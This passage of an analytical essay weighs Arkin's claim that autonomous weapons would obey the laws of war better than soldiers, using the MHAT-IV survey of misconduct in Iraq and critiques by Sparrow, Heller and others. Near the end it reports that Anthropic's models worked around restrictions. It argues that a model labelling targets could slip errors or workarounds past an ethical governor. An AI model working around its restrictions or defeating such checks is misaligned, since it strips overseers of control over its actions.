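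The Pentagon conceded part of this. In a report to Congress on the MHAT-IV findings, the Department of Defense (2008) called its ethics training the finest in the world but said that no training could completely prevent violations. This is a much weaker claim than that normal people cannot obey. Training can also probably do more than a single session of 90 minutes or less achieves. For instance, the Marine Corps had raised recruits' instruction in core values from 14 hours to 41.5, according to the same report. The report gives no figures on whether the Marines' conduct improved.

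Neither the Army's next survey in Iraq nor the Navy's similar survey of its sailors can show whether the improvement in that one brigade lasted or spread. For U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) VI* (2009), researchers selected platoons at random, which removed a major weakness of the 2006 and 2007 samples, but the report has no section on battlefield ethics. The Navy's survey also left out the ethics questions.

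### Why some soldiers mistreat civilians

Arkin traces misconduct to human nature, so its causes matter to his argument. Warner and colleagues tested whether the link MHAT-IV found between mental health problems and mistreatment remained after they accounted for combat.

The analysis used the 421 answers from after the training, in which 28 soldiers reported needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Before adjustment, soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had 4.2 times the odds of reporting such mistreatment as those who did not. After adjustment for combat exposure, depression, time off base and personal background, the ratio fell to 1.0, which means no association. Combat exposure remained a strong predictor. Each extra point on a 45-point scale raised the odds by about 7 percent, so a soldier who scored ten points higher had roughly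 double the odds.

The evidence on depression is less clear. After the same adjustment, soldiers with symptoms of depression still had 2.9 times the odds of mistreating civilians (p = 0.051). The study had only 28 cases, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Differences in combat exposure may explain why the 2007 survey appears to contradict the result on PTSD. Its analysts found that 19.1 percent of soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress had needlessly damaged property, compared with 9.9 percent of the rest, even after adjusting for hours spent outside the base. But those hours are only a rough measure of combat, because a soldier can spend a quiet day on patrol or be ambushed within ten minutes.

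*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013), which Castro and McGurk co-authored, also found only a weak association between PTSD and unethical conduct, with a coefficient of 0.04. Aggression had the strongest association at 0.30, followed by witnessing atrocities at 0.14 and fighting at 0.13.

Mental health may still matter indirectly. In *Association Between Unethical Battlefield Conduct and Mental Health*, Blanc, Warner and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and proposed that conditions such as PTSD can lead to misconduct by provoking anger or making it harder to control. If so, a statistical model that controls for aggression could understate the importance of PTSD. The proposal fits Arkin's emphasis on anger, but the paper drew it from earlier research and did not test it with new data.

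Violations could also cause mental health problems, rather than result from them. The Department of Defense told Congress that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to violations. The department thought it more likely that service members sometimes do things in combat that later cause them guilt, remorse or depression, though it cited no data for this. Thompson and Jetly think both explanations are probably true at times, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between them.

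The evidence on combat helps Arkin in one respect, because no army can remove combat from war, but it does not show that combat overwhelms normal people. In the post-training survey, 139 soldiers spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base, and they had seen more than twice as much combat as the others. Of these, 123 reported neither needlessly damaging property nor needlessly hitting anyone in the previous three months. So did 34 of the 42 who screened positive for PTSD.

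## Whether soldiers' failings show that machines would do better

Even a precise count of soldiers' misconduct would not show whether machines would do better. If one soldier in ten mistreats civilians, a machine might do better or much worse. Comparing them requires a figure for the machine that measures the same conduct in similar conditions.

### Counting encounters instead of people

The figure that matters is the rate of unlawful harm per encounter. This is the share of meetings between a soldier or machine and a possible civilian that end in unlawful harm. MHAT-IV gives the share of people who did something at least once. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers:

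r = p × a / n

Here r is the rate per encounter, p is the share of respondents who committed the act, a is the average number of times each of them did so, and n is the average number of encounters per respondent.

About 10 percent of the 1,767 soldiers and Marines, or 177 people, reported mistreating noncombatants, so p is 0.1. The table uses invented values for a and n.

| Invented case | Acts per offender (a) | Encounters per respondent (n) | Rate per encounter (r) |
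|---|---|---|---|
| Single acts, frequent contact with civilians | 1 | 500 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Repeated acts, little contact with civilians | 5 | 50 | About 1 in 100 |

Both cases fit the survey equally well, but the rate of unlawful harm in the second is fifty times that in the first. A machine that unlawfully harmed a civilian in 1 of every 1,000 encounters would do so at five times the soldiers' rate in the first case and one-tenth of their rate in the second.

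The Army could probably narrow down the value of a, because the questionnaire asked how often respondents had done each thing, up to "five or more times". But the ethics questions did not cover how many civilians each respondent had met.

A fair comparison of robots and soldiers also has to account for conditions. MHAT-IV covered units with heavy exposure to combat, fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. A robot patrolling an empty stretch of sea would have a lower rate of violations than those units regardless of the quality of its software. The comparison also has to hold effectiveness constant, because a robot that never fires cannot shoot the wrong person. Arkin accepts this in his 2013 essay, where he asks that robots obey the law better than soldiers do without performing the mission any worse.

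A lower rate also does not guarantee less total harm. If a machine harmed civilians half as often per encounter as soldiers do, but an army used it for three times as many encounters, total harm would rise by half.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe the research needed for a real comparison. For each rule in the laws of war, researchers would list the mental tasks needed to obey it. They would measure how well machines perform those tasks, forecast how much the machines will improve, and do the same for soldiers. They would then identify the situations in which each does better.

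One of Trabucco and Heller's examples is a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. A soldier or a machine must recognize that the women are wearing ordinary clothes without a fighters' emblem, cutting grass rather than digging defensive positions, and holding sickles rather than rifles. Testers could show soldiers and machines the same thousand scenes and count the errors. Writing after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they found no systematic comparison of soldiers and machines.

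### Insults, blows and lethal fire

Arkin's ethical governor would not prevent the kinds of misconduct that MHAT-IV counted. Respondents reported that soldiers insulted, hit or kicked civilians and damaged property needlessly, but the governor controls only whether a robot may fire. Even if every armed robot in Iraq in 2006 had carried a flawless governor, soldiers could still have done all of this.

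A robot that searched houses in place of soldiers would presumably not curse at the families, but that doesn't show it could recognize a civilian before shooting. The two questions about rules of engagement are more relevant to the use of lethal force, but a unit can break such a rule without hurting anyone, and we can't tell from the answers what the units did.

MHAT-IV also included questions about combat experiences, four of which the blog Daily Kos transcribed from a figure in the report. In response to one, 13 percent of soldiers and 14 percent of Marines said they had been directly responsible for the death of an enemy combatant. None of the four concerns the death of a noncombatant, though the full questionnaire may have included such a question.

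In February 2006, months before the MHAT-IV survey, the Sun Journal (2006) printed a Department of Veterans Affairs statistic that 28 percent of Iraq veterans reported being responsible for the death of a noncombatant. The newspaper did not say which survey this came from or which troops it covered. The figure is closer to Arkin's subject than any of the twelve findings he lists, but it does not measure crime, because a soldier can be responsible for a civilian's death through an honest mistake or a lawful attack.

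### Telling civilians from fighters

Trabucco and Heller report that the roboticist Noel Sharkey gave three reasons why autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from fighters well enough to satisfy the law. Their sensors may detect a human being but can determine little else about the person. The law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into code. The common sense that soldiers use to interpret a situation may be impossible to compute in practice.

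Arkin agrees that engineers have not solved this problem, but he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to solving it.

Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law relies mostly on what is visible. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever his intentions, and a soldier who wants to surrender has to show it, for example by raising his hands. This works well for armies in uniform but less well for Iraq, where insurgents dressed as civilians. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

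In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, and he thinks the critics win the first. A machine would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. The ethical governor does not help with this, and Sparrow says it also treats ethics as a tidy set of rules, although moral judgment depends heavily on context. Arkin answers that a robot does not need a human's full moral faculties to obey the law better than soldiers do.

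Arkin has also suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that this gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that it does not work when communications fail. Others have proposed that the robot call for help only when it is unsure, but a robot that cannot judge ethical questions reliably may also fail to recognize when it faces one.

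Sparrow finds Arkin's case stronger in restricted settings, where identifying legitimate targets is easier. There are few civilians around a submarine, and tanks and military aircraft look different from civilian vehicles on radar and infrared. Sparrow thinks machines might even be more reliable than people there, although recognizing a crippled ship that can no longer fight would remain hard. He considers the prospects remote in cities and in counterinsurgency.

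MHAT-IV offers no human baseline for submarine warfare or air combat, where Sparrow expects machines to do best.

### Whether soldiers set the right standard

Sparrow also questions whether it is enough for robots to behave better than soldiers. If most forces killed three civilians for every ten enemy fighters, a force that deliberately or negligently killed only two per ten could not defend itself by pointing to the others. People can choose not to attack civilians, so Sparrow thinks it is reasonable to expect them to follow the rules perfectly, even though they seldom do. In his view, sending a machine that will predictably break the rules makes sense only to someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths.

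Heller judges weapons by their consequences, and he replies that every weapon and every soldier makes errors. If a machine's errors kill fewer civilians than a soldier's, he sees no moral case for preferring the soldier. This is a strong reply when the alternative to the machine is a soldier who would kill more people. But it depends on knowing both error rates, so it cannot support an argument based on only one.

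Sparrow's other objection would apply even if robots had a perfect safety record. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that the ethics of war requires a relationship of respect between the person who kills and the person who dies. When a robot chooses the target, that relationship seems to be missing. Sparrow acknowledges a difficulty for this view, since an officer who launches a cruise missile may not know whom it will kill either, and a robot may likewise be just a tool.

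He therefore relies on social convention. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone is deeply disrespectful, much as they feel about mutilating a corpse, and he thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons. He admits that the case is weaker than critics might like, and it could weaken further if people got used to the weapons. But it does not depend on how well soldiers behave, so data on their misconduct cannot refute it.

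### Unlawful orders and who writes the rules

A soldier can refuse an order to kill civilians, but several philosophers have argued that a robot could not, because it has no values of its own. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its commander says. He cites the two-key lock in Arkin's design.

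Heller adds that soldiers often obey. In one study, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. He also infers from the large number of civilians murdered in wars that soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they disobey them. That inference is weak because the death toll doesn't include orders that soldiers refused or that commanders never gave because they expected a refusal.

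The protection also depends on who controls the software. A government that wants to massacre civilians can leave the rule out, or label a whole district as hostile. It would have to persuade or frighten many soldiers into taking part, whereas a single software change could reach every robot. A locked rule would help most in an army whose leaders want to obey the law but whose local commanders sometimes do not. MHAT-IV provides little evidence on this point because its ethics questions did not cover whether anyone had received or refused an unlawful order.

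### The claim that robots would not rape

Some defenders of robot soldiers add that robots would not rape. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that such arguments used rape victims' bodies "as a tool of political argument to justify weapons development". The Duck of Minerva post cites her objection in its response to a philosopher who made a version of this claim.

A defender could reply that the claim may be true whatever the motive for making it, since a robot has no sexual desire. But the post points out that armed forces also use rape as a deliberate tactic, and argues that a machine that learned from their conduct might copy it. A simpler objection is that Arkin's robots would work alongside soldiers, so any soldier inclined to rape would still be there. MHAT-IV's conduct questions did not cover sexual violence.

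### Heller's evidence of human error

Of these arguments, only Arkin's and the Duck of Minerva post's discuss the survey's findings in detail. Sparrow refers to the survey without naming it when he says that Arkin's evidence on American soldiers in Iraq shows persuasively that soldiers are "quite bad at behaving ethically". That concedes too much, since about 90 percent of respondents reported no mistreatment. Heller's 2023 article cites a similar finding, that angry American soldiers were more likely to hit noncombatants, but takes it secondhand from a Canadian military journal.

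Heller relies much more on psychology experiments. In one, military cadets saw a face and then had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or an ordinary object. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, police officers under high anxiety shot almost one in five surrendering suspects, nearly double the share under low anxiety.

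These experiments are better evidence than MHAT-IV for the comparison Arkin wants to make, because they count errors per decision to shoot. They also cover honest mistakes, which may kill more civilians than cruelty does. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 50 percent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. But decisions in a laboratory differ from those in combat, and the experiments tested no machines.

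Sharkey would rather spend money on training soldiers than on what he calls technological "hopeware". Heller answers that training does little to remove biases in judgment. In a test of naval officers who judged the threat from approaching aircraft, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. This is compatible with Warner and colleagues' finding that reported abuse fell after ethics training, because training can reduce deliberate abuse, such as kicking civilians, without preventing errors such as mistaking a drill for a gun.

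Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that Heller compares flawed humans with an ideal machine. They point out that his figures on machine accuracy came from companies. One company claimed 94.78 percent accuracy at recognizing objects. Another claimed in a promotional video that its product, meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels, could identify weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty.

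Even a detector that really was 95 percent accurate could make an alarming number of mistakes in a war. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed. It would flag nine or ten armed people and about 50 unarmed ones, so roughly five out of six people it flagged would be unarmed.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how machine errors can be compared with human errors when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller points to the experiments and to marksmanship data, including an Army simulation in which a quarter of 2,000 soldiers hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets. Poor aim can kill bystanders, but missing a shot is a different error from choosing the wrong target, so Bo's objection largely stands.

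In 2023, Heller called it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers, and he expected their accuracy to give them an advantage even in close urban combat. By 2025 he was more cautious, and thought that matching soldiers in dense cities might take decades and might never happen. He also argues that a state must prove its weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. Evidence of soldiers' failings lowers the standard a weapon must meet, but it cannot show that any weapon meets it.

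### Evidence on machines up to late 2026

The 2025 exchange produced no measured rate of unlawful attacks by an autonomous weapon, and no military appears to have published one. Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention, but Heller wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether either country had used them that way.

More is known about software that proposes targets for people to approve. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that users of Project Maven, an American system, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bo cites a source who said that staff using Lavender, an Israeli system, often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Because a person approves each attack, these are not autonomous weapons, but if that person barely looks, it is hard to say whether a mistake is the person's or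 the software's. Bo concludes that humans and machines are the wrong things to compare. Researchers could still compare soldiers who use such a system with soldiers who do not.

The Duck of Minerva post's 2017 claim that the most advanced AI systems were about as intelligent as an ant is out of date. By late 2026, AI models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Sharkey's doubts about common-sense reasoning now look weaker. But success at software tasks does not show that a machine can recognize a wounded fighter through smoke, and a more capable system may also find more ways around a rule.

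Some evidence of that last problem comes from the AI company Anthropic, which reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions. These models were not weapons, so their behavior doesn't show how often any weapon would err.

That behavior does bear on Arkin's claim that engineers can build machines without the causes of human misconduct. Arkin attributes much of that misconduct to anger, fear and revenge. A model can break a rule without any of these, just because the rule prevents it from completing its task. Arkin could fairly reply that this is why he put the governor outside the software that proposes attacks. That separation would help only if the governor gets reliable information. If an AI model also labels the targets and estimates the civilian harm, the governor could fail to catch that model's errors or workarounds.

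At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, governments decided to begin drafting common rules on autonomous weapons.
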